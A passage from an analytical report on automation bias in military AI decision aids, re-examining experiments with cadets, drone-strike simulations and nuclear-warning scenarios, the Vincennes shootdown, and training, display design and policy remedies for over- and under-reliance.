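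The first percentages are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The adjusted rates are about twice as high because they come from a regression on the 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong and the researchers had full data. By either measure, cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion, and conclude that people rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The counts do not support that conclusion. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. If cadets had rejected right advice 229 times, their first answer must have been wrong in at least 229 of those 258 rounds, or 89 per cent. Yet the same cadets had got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right. The row must therefore include many rounds in which the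 cadet and the AI already agreed on the right answer.

The same problem affects the figures for wrong advice, because only a person who was right at first can switch to a wrong answer. If both groups were as accurate in the test as in practice, the cadets could have been misled about 199 times and were misled 20 times, or 10 per cent. The civilians, who got 52 per cent right in practice, could have been misled about 414 times and were misled 143 times, or 35 per cent. On this basis the cadets did even better than in the published comparison, and slightly better than the dermatologists who gave up 14 per cent of their correct answers.

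A similar estimate suggests that cadets rejected about half of the right advice they needed, but it rests on a remainder of only about 29 rounds in which they accepted it. A few rounds more or fewer would change the estimate a lot, so the experiment leaves the cadets' rate of under-reliance largely unknown. Rejecting the advice when they disagreed with it was also the better policy, because an adviser with the accuracy of a coin toss is right in only 23 per cent of its disagreements with someone who is right 77 per cent of the time.

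### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better judges of when to rely on it. The cadets knew more about AI, with an average background score of 0.41 against 0.25. But background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the regression controlled for group (0.069, standard error 0.116), so this measure of knowledge does not capture what protected the cadets. The regression also assumed a straight-line effect, so it would miss a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn found.

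Other differences between the groups could explain the gap:

- The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. ChatGPT appeared between the two, and the later group had seen many more examples of AI making mistakes.
- The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets but only 43 per cent of the civilians.
- The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, and earned a small bonus in a course they were taking. They also had a professional reason to take the task seriously.

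Attention may be the most important of these. The civilians' practice score was 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who clicked at random both times would switch from a right answer to a wrong one in a quarter of the rounds with wrong advice, even without trusting the AI. Some of the civilians' 18 per cent may therefore be due to carelessness. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill and attention.

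The experiment could not detect errors of omission either. Participants always gave a first answer and then received advice, so nobody could overlook an aircraft because the machine had raised no alert. A Patriot crew watching an almost empty screen for hours is more exposed to that risk than to the one the cadets faced.

The most useful result on trust propensity is that attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice (coefficient 0.071, standard error 0.116). The size of the standard error implies that the coefficient is the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in attitude, which would raise a rate of 18 per cent to about 19, with a 95 per cent interval of about 16 to 23 per cent. In the civilian experiments on wrong advice, each extra point on a five-point scale went with two to four more acceptances per 100. An effect of that size falls within the interval, so the result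 is evidence against a strong influence of disposition but not against a weak one. The seven attitude statements measure opinions of AI in general, which are related to propensity to trust machines but not the same thing.

Cadets' trust in AI averaged 0.61 and civilians' 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits, more worried about its dangers, and much less likely to agree that it is more accurate than humans. These opinions partly cancel out in a single trust score but could lead to quite different behaviour.

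Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. Civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Neither group treated AI and human advisers very differently. Overall switching is about twice as high in the paper's summary tables as in these figures, so the ratio between the cadets' two rates is more reliable than the rates themselves. These results fit the view that people respond to how reliable an adviser seems, and suggest that some of what researchers call automation bias is a willingness to take advice from anyone.

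### Random advice about drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports very different results. Participants flew simulated drone missions over 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had.

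After the participant answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its opinion, which randomly disagreed with the participant's half of the time. The participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile. Participants never learned whether they had been right. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers also told them that sparing an enemy would lead to innocent deaths, so that never firing was not a safe choice.

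| | Students in a laboratory | American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| People | 135 | 423 |
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

People kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time when the robot agreed with them. When the robot disagreed, the online group's accuracy fell below chance. Participants were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally", which suggests that they took the decision to kill seriously and still deferred to the robot in most cases.

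People who considered the robot more intelligent gave in to it more often, as the reliability view predicts. Online participants rated the robot's task ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so it was reasonable for them to defer. By the same method as the 79 per cent calculation, someone who is 55 per cent sure of an answer and thinks the robot is right 75 per cent of the time should expect the robot to be right in about 71 per cent of disagreements. The participants' mistake was in what they believed about the robot, which they had little chance to correct.

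Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have concluded that the robot was faulty because it often disagreed with them. But frequent disagreement over 12 rounds is little evidence of a fault. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would disagree with a student who was right 72 per cent of the time in about a third of rounds, and in 6 or more rounds out of 12 about one time in six. The robot said at the start that it could make mistakes, but that is also true of a very good robot.

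### Why the drone results look so different from the cadets'

The figures of 58 per cent and 3.9 per cent differ partly because they have different denominators. Holbrook and colleagues divided by the cases in which the robot disagreed, and Kahn and colleagues divided by all the easier rounds with AI advice. A fairer comparison uses only the cases in which the person was right at first and the machine was wrong. The students' overall figures imply that they gave in to about 53 per cent of such advice, if their first answers were as accurate in those cases as in the rest. That is still about five times the rough figure of 10 per cent for cadets.

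The tasks probably account for most of it. Cadets who doubted the AI could compare the aircraft with the guide, at least in the easier rounds, while students who doubted the robot had only a fading memory of a symbol. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) separates weak automation bias, where people follow a machine without looking at readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where they follow it despite knowing of that evidence. A cadet who accepted a wrong label showed one or the other. The students had no readily available evidence, so their behaviour does not fit neatly into either category.

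Cadets also knew how good they were, because they had practised on five aircraft with feedback. The students had a single practice round, in which the robot agreed with them, and rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. Those who kept their answers when the robot disagreed were initially more confident (66) than those who changed them (49).

The robot's manner explains little of its influence. It spoke, gestured and repeated its opinion just before the decision to fire, which may have felt like pressure, but a life-sized robot swayed people no more than a projection of it. In the online experiment, a faceless machine that gave its opinions in a text box changed people's minds in 65 per cent of disagreements, compared with 68 per cent for the talking humanoid.

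The difference between soldiers and civilians cannot explain the whole gap either, because the civilians who identified aircraft accepted roughly 35 per cent of the wrong advice, also well below the students' figure. Operators are probably more like the cadets when they have a clear radar picture and time to study it, and more like the students when they have seen a track for a few seconds among dozens of others.

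### A false warning of nuclear attack

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises a small experiment, from an undergraduate thesis, that gave 113 people contrary evidence and a reason to trust the machine. They judged five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

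In the last crisis the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but an AI put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a strike. Of the people who had seen the AI perform well in all four earlier crises, 31.4 per cent launched a strike, compared with 8.8 per cent of those with no AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI make one obvious error.

These percentages correspond to 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44. The increase with an AI that seemed reliable is 23 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 5 to 41. Because Tao assigned the AI's record experimentally, the result is decent evidence that a short run of success can make people follow a recommendation that the visible data do not support. Four successes are weak grounds for starting a nuclear war, since four guesses made by tossing a coin would all be correct one time in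 16.

The experiment is weaker evidence about machines in particular, because it had no group with a human adviser, and a trusted colleague might have had the same effect. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and the key result comes from a single scenario. Tao did not test whether people who had seen the AI err once would also ignore a correct warning from it.

### The danger of rejecting good advice

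Kahn and colleagues argue that under-reliance can be just as harmful as over-reliance, although it gets less attention. They cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. International efforts also emphasize over-reliance. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to reduce automation bias by training personnel.

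When the aid is good, the numbers support their argument. An operator in the first example who rejects the aid in every disagreement avoids 7 errors per 100 cases but makes 27 others. The dermatologists came close to this pattern, accepting only 10 per cent of the available corrections. In air defence, missing some of those corrections would let attackers through, and Patriot's success against Iraqi missiles in 2003 depended on crews willing to rely on the system.

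Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice may not be equally serious errors, for two reasons. When hostile aircraft are rare, most of the hostile labels a wary operator rejects will be wrong. A software fault in the aid can also mislead every crew using it at once, whereas operators who rely on their own judgement are less likely to all make the same mistake. Over-reliance may therefore be more dangerous in crowded skies with few attackers, while under-reliance may be more dangerous in a heavy attack.

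The standard example of lethal under-reliance is the USS *Vincennes* shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) only partly supports Kahn and colleagues' account that the crew overrode a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. Aegis had collected accurate data showing the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft. People had to make that judgement, so the crew had no "civilian" label to reject.

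The crew's belief that they faced an Iranian F-14 fighter began when one operator's display briefly picked up a military transponder code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both military and civilian flights. The operator had left the display pointing at the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the departing airliner. The crew attributed a real signal to the wrong aircraft and acted on it, which looks more like an error of commission than distrust of a machine.

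The second mistake was the belief that the aircraft was diving towards the ship, when it was climbing and above 13,000 feet. Medical experts advising the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress rejects data that do not fit what they expect. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history written for the US Navy, gives another explanation. The captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, but the computer had reassigned that number to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so the answer described that jet instead. *The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, also examines this mix-up as a possible cause.

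These explanations differ on what was at fault. Early reports, such as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, held the sailors responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* pointed to training, citing a government audit that found too little practice under stress in Aegis's operational tests. In *Machine Failing*, Ding blames the shootdown on a failure of software development that made the crew likely to fail. Crowe's recommendations give this view some support, since he wanted the main screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

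Rules also contributed to the shootdown. Under local guidance, ships were to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy until they could show otherwise, and General George Crist, head of US Central Command, later ordered a correction. Crowe thought that the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat even without the F-14 label. He also thought the false report of a dive was probably not decisive, while Crist thought it may have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, better use of the Aegis data on altitude might not have saved the airliner.

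Much of the trust involved was trust in people. The officer advising the captain on air threats had a display in front of him showing the aircraft climbing, but he relied on the shouted reports of sailors he had worked with. He testified, "I had no reason to doubt them". If he had trusted them less, he might have looked at the display. The captain in turn relied on him.

A nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft with less advanced equipment. Its commander, David Carlson, saw a steady climb and no sign of a fighter's radar, according to Cox, and correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. He did not tell the *Vincennes* because he assumed the cruiser's Aegis radar gave it a better picture than he had.

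## What selection, training, design and rules can do about over-reliance

If an army thinks trusting operators cause over-reliance, it could select warier ones. If it blames the machine's apparent reliability, it could train operators to recognise errors or redesign the display. If it blames command rules, it could rewrite them. It could combine these measures, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

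### Turning away the most trusting candidates

Suppose an air-defence branch gives every candidate a propensity questionnaire and rejects the quarter with the highest scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the candidates who remain average 0.42 standard deviations below the original pool. Multiplying by 0.15, the corrected workplace correlation between propensity and risk taking, gives the fall in average risk taking:

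0.42 × 0.15 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

About 47 of every 100 remaining candidates would take more risks than the median of the original pool, compared with 50 before. About 42 of every 100 rejected candidates would have taken fewer risks than that median. The branch would need a third more candidates to fill the same posts. The fall is only 0.05 with the rough uncorrected correlation of 0.12, which suits a noisy questionnaire better.

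The effect on how often people accept wrong advice would be similarly small. If candidates' trust scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, rejecting the most trusting quarter lowers the average by 0.3 points. Going by the civilian experiments, those selected would accept about one fewer of every 100 pieces of wrong advice. Selection would also exclude people who rightly rely on good advice, as the more trusting dermatologists did.

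The same multiplication shows what else would change if the other correlations in the 2007 meta-analysis held for operators.

| Behaviour | Correlation with propensity | Change in the average after rejecting the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Task performance | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Citizenship behaviour | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | −0.28 | +0.12 |

Misconduct in the branch, which includes ignoring safety procedures, would rise twice as much as risk taking would fall. The misconduct figure is uncertain, but if the two mattered equally, even half that rise would cancel the benefit of less risk taking.

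Researchers also disagree about whether trusting people follow advice more. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. They note that a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues treated predisposition to trust as the main driver of automation bias. But when Klingbeil and colleagues gave 319 people advice in a financial game, those with a higher propensity to trust followed it less, while those with more trust in the particular situation followed it more.

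Another problem with a selection test is that candidates who want the post can probably guess which answers the branch prefers. They would have less reason to disguise their answers if the branch used the scores only to decide how to train them. High scorers might get extra practice at catching errors, and low scorers at accepting good advice.

Giving trusting and wary operators different courses makes sense only if each group gains more from its own course than from the other. To test this, researchers would have to assign operators from both groups to the courses at random, then count how often they accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. A sample of about 125 people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one course changes behaviour by half a standard deviation more than the other. About 500 would be needed for the same chance of detecting that this advantage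 is half a standard deviation larger for trusting people, because each group is only half the sample and the comparison includes the chance error from both. The study of Army aviators by Ranes and colleagues was far too small for this. The attitude to monitoring that Merritt and colleagues measured may be a better basis for tailoring, since it directly concerns checking.

### Showing operators how the machine fails

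Seeing a machine fail once can change what people do next. In Tao's nuclear-warning experiment, people who had seen the AI make one obvious error were 22 percentage points less likely to launch a strike than those who had seen only successes (95 per cent interval about 5 to 40). However, the test came at most a few short crises after the error, so the result is weak evidence of what an operator would do a month later.

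Other research suggests that practice with automation that sometimes errs helps. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An army would not want less accurate aids in combat, but it can vary their accuracy in a simulator.

The order in which people see a machine's strengths and weaknesses also affects how much they rely on it. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues with 116 people, described by Romeo and Conti, those who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what the system could do. Training that consists mainly of failures could therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

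Teaching people about the task may avoid this, because it helps them tell wrong advice from right. Romeo and Conti describe several attempts to teach or warn users:

- Dikmen and Burns had 40 students evaluate loans with an AI. Students who received information about lending relied less on its wrong predictions.
- Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people choose between job candidates. Those who knew that the system could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and more thorough checking went with better decisions.
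- Tatasciore and Loft gave 160 undergraduates managing simulated uncrewed vehicles feedback on how well their trust was calibrated. It did not help them.
- Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists favourable or unfavourable information about AI before they read mammograms. It made no significant difference.

A warning can persuade someone to check, but the check is useful only if the person knows what an error looks like. That may be why general information about AI did not help the radiologists. Romeo and Conti report the direction of these effects but not their size, and describe no follow-up tests weeks or months later.

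Long professional training has a measurable but limited effect on over-reliance. Bond and colleagues asked 30 physicians to interpret heart tracings, some with a wrong automated diagnosis attached. Wrong diagnoses cut the accuracy of the 15 cardiology fellows from 85 to 42 per cent, and that of the other physicians from 86 to 27 per cent. Some of the fellows' advantage may come from who becomes a cardiologist rather than from the training.

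There is a simple reason to expect short training to wear off. Suppose an operator sees 20 labels in training, 4 of them wrong, and afterwards averages everything seen so far. If no errors come to light in the next *n* labels, the operator's estimate of the error rate is

4/(20 + *n*)

The operator's estimate of the aid's error rate starts at 20 per cent, falls to 5 per cent after 60 labels and to less than 2 per cent after 200. If the aid mislabels 5 per cent of aircraft and nobody discovers the errors, the operator is too wary at first, right at about 60 labels, and too trusting after that. Regular practice with known errors would correct the estimate, but experiments would have to determine how often operators need it.

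Software updates can also make earlier training obsolete. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes how drivers sometimes receive new automated functions in an over-the-air update, without having to read the accompanying notes or pass a test. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users' understanding of a system. An air-defence branch could apply this by requiring crews to requalify whenever an update changes which aircraft the aid misidentifies.

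In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) consider rigorous training necessary but "not a panacea", because automation has left air-defence operators with few tasks, some of them at times impossibly complex. They studied human-machine interaction mainly through systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft, and this choice of cases tends to make the operators' job look hopeless. Still, a Patriot unit made the same kinds of mistake after special training, and the West Point cadets' better results may be due as much to attention as to education.

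### Designing a display that people will question

Cognitive forcing functions are display features that make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them on 199 people choosing substitutes for ingredients in meals. One group made a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait for the suggestion, and a third saw it only on request. When the AI was wrong, these groups over-relied on it significantly less than people whose display showed an explanation or the AI's uncertainty. People performed about equally well with both kinds of design when the AI was right.

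People trusted and liked the forcing designs less, even though they worked better. A branch that chose its displays based on operators' preferences might therefore pick one that encourages over-reliance. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so using them could widen the differences between operators.

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them an AI's can reduce over-reliance, but it has drawbacks. Agudo and colleagues found that people assessing a defendant's guilt sided with an AI's wrong assessments significantly more often if they saw the AI's assessment before forming their own. But in medical tests by Cabitza and colleagues, showing the AI's advice first improved overall accuracy, although it also made wrong advice more influential. Physicians who judged first sometimes clung to their own answers, and sometimes trusted the AI too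 much later if it had agreed with them.

The result also depends on the task and the time available. In both the dermatology and drone-strike experiments, participants made their own judgement first, but the drone students gave in to wrong advice far more often. They were judging from a fading memory, which gave them little basis for defending their answer. Cao and colleagues found that people relied more on an AI when they had less time for the final decision, and trusted themselves more when they had longer to look beforehand. A Patriot crew with ten seconds has little time either to look beforehand or to make the final decision.

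Explanations, a popular remedy for over-reliance, can increase the acceptance of wrong advice. In the mammogram experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, heatmaps marked the areas that had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to produce over-diagnosis, probably because radiologists focused on the marked areas and neglected the rest. The overall differences between groups were not significant, so this experiment is only suggestive. Vered and colleagues also concluded, from two experiments with 720 people in total, that explanations reinforced unwarranted trust.

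Changing the amount of detail in an explanation does not reliably prevent over-reliance. Jacobs and colleagues tested 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants and found simple explanations especially misleading when the recommendation was wrong. Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations overloaded people selecting staff. Naiseh and colleagues tried several explanation formats on 41 people screening chemotherapy prescriptions, and none made wrong recommendations much easier to spot.

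In an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 participants solved mazes with an AI, and explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. A person can presumably compare a suggested route with the walls of the maze. An explanation of why the Patriot software classified the Tornado as a missile would have been harder to use. The aircraft's flight path matched the software's criteria, so a truthful explanation might have made the crew more confident in the classification. They needed to know that the criteria also matched aircraft coming in to land.

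Showing an aid's confidence could help operators decide when to overrule it. Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time on four-fifths of aircraft and 70 per cent of the time on the rest. An operator who is right 80 per cent of the time on both kinds can follow the aid when it shows high confidence and use their own judgement otherwise. This gives 92 correct labels per 100, compared with 90 from always following the aid. But if poor radar returns also reduce the operator's accuracy to 70 per cent on the difficult aircraft, the gain disappears. Several medical teams have proposed showing uncertainty, but in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment it reduced over-reliance less than the forcing functions did.

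Designers can also prompt people to verify. Kupfer and colleagues found that people checked less when a dashboard gave each job candidate one overall score than when it gave separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions were no worse. An aid that shows only "hostile" is like the dashboard with one score. But prompts alone may not be enough. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot had ignored repeated alerts to keep hands on the wheel. The Army aviators followed prompts to switch on automation more often when their workload was high, but nobody has shown that busy operators would respond as readily to a prompt that gave them more work.

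A second system could also do some of the checking. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026, several targeting experts hope that software will compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab, which appeared in public information. It would miss errors shared by the targeting data and the public sources, and people could stop checking targets themselves if the software went a long time without flagging anything.

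### What the rules require

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires displays that trained operators can easily understand and that give clear feedback on the system's status. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also review training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand a system's limits under realistic conditions.

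The directive never mentions automation bias and does not require anyone to measure over-reliance. However, it lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure, and it requires realistic testing, so a tester could choose to include wrong recommendations in the tests.

The directive's scope also leaves gaps. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so whether it covers an aid like Maven depends on how closely officials connect the aid to a weapon. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, though their crews must still receive the required training. The exemption probably covers much of what Patriot and AEGIS do.

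The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline had passed by the end of September, but it is unclear whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. NDTV reports that the new doctrine tells the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. These would have no operator to rely too much on a recommendation, but commanders could still over-rely on the systems when deciding where to use them.

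The doctrine holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use. This helps decide whom to punish, but it may do little to prevent over-reliance. Kupfer and colleagues found that emphasising participants' responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked the AI. The participants were choosing job candidates, however, and the prospect of a court martial might have a stronger effect on commanders.

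The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries have endorsed, calls for personnel who use or approve the use of military AI to have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Including those who approve its use is sensible, because a senior officer can accept a wrong recommendation without seeing the display. But the declaration is a political commitment, not a treaty, and its provision on automation bias does not call for testing whether the training works.

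A UN expert group is discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its provisional text of May 2025, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The word "detect" comes closest to requiring states to measure the bias, but the text sets no method or acceptable rate, and a state could comply by mitigating the bias instead. The draft had no legal force, and it is unclear what had become of it by the end of 2026.

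Bode and Watts argue that binding law should go further and require operators to understand how a system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's decisions. A law could set these conditions without requiring anyone to measure them, but it would be hard to show that a crew can scrutinise a machine's decisions without testing the crew on some wrong ones.

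An instructor could measure over-reliance without much difficulty by inserting wrong recommendations into simulator exercises and recording how many the crews accept. If the true acceptance rate is 10 per cent, about 140 wrong recommendations, ten for each of 14 operators, would be enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. Somewhat more would be needed if each operator tends to repeat the same mistakes. The instructor would also need to count the correct recommendations that crews reject, because a crew could otherwise get a perfect score by ignoring the aid.

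### When checking costs lives

Any of these remedies could make operators slower or more doubtful, and attackers may get through while a crew is checking. The directive allows for this risk by defining minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets".

More recent American policy gives greater weight to the risk of delay. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum that tells commanders to weigh this risk alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. The memorandum concerns how quickly officials approve equipment and does not change the rules for using it, but the same argument applies to an operator who sees an incoming drone on the screen.

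The strength of the argument depends on what share of the aid's hostile labels are right. Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of the wrong labels, but the delay it causes lets 10 per cent of real attackers through. The table compares a heavy attack, in which 95 of every 100 hostile labels are right, with the earlier illustration of Iraq in 2003, in which only 18 of every 100 were.

| Per 100 hostile labels | Heavy attack | Few attackers in a crowded sky |
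|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft that the check saves | 4 | about 66 |
| Attackers that the delay lets through | 9 or 10 | about 2 |

If both kinds of error do equal harm, checking is clearly right in the crowded sky but a mistake in the heavy attack, where it would be worthwhile only if the delay let through fewer than about 4 per cent of attackers. A missile that hit a barracks might do far more harm than the loss of one aircraft, which would lower that limit.

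A sensible rule would require checks in quiet periods and relax them under heavy attack. But someone then has to recognise when the situation has changed and switch procedures correctly. In 2003, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby as such a safeguard, but the order to bring the launchers to ready led to the F/A-18 shootdown.
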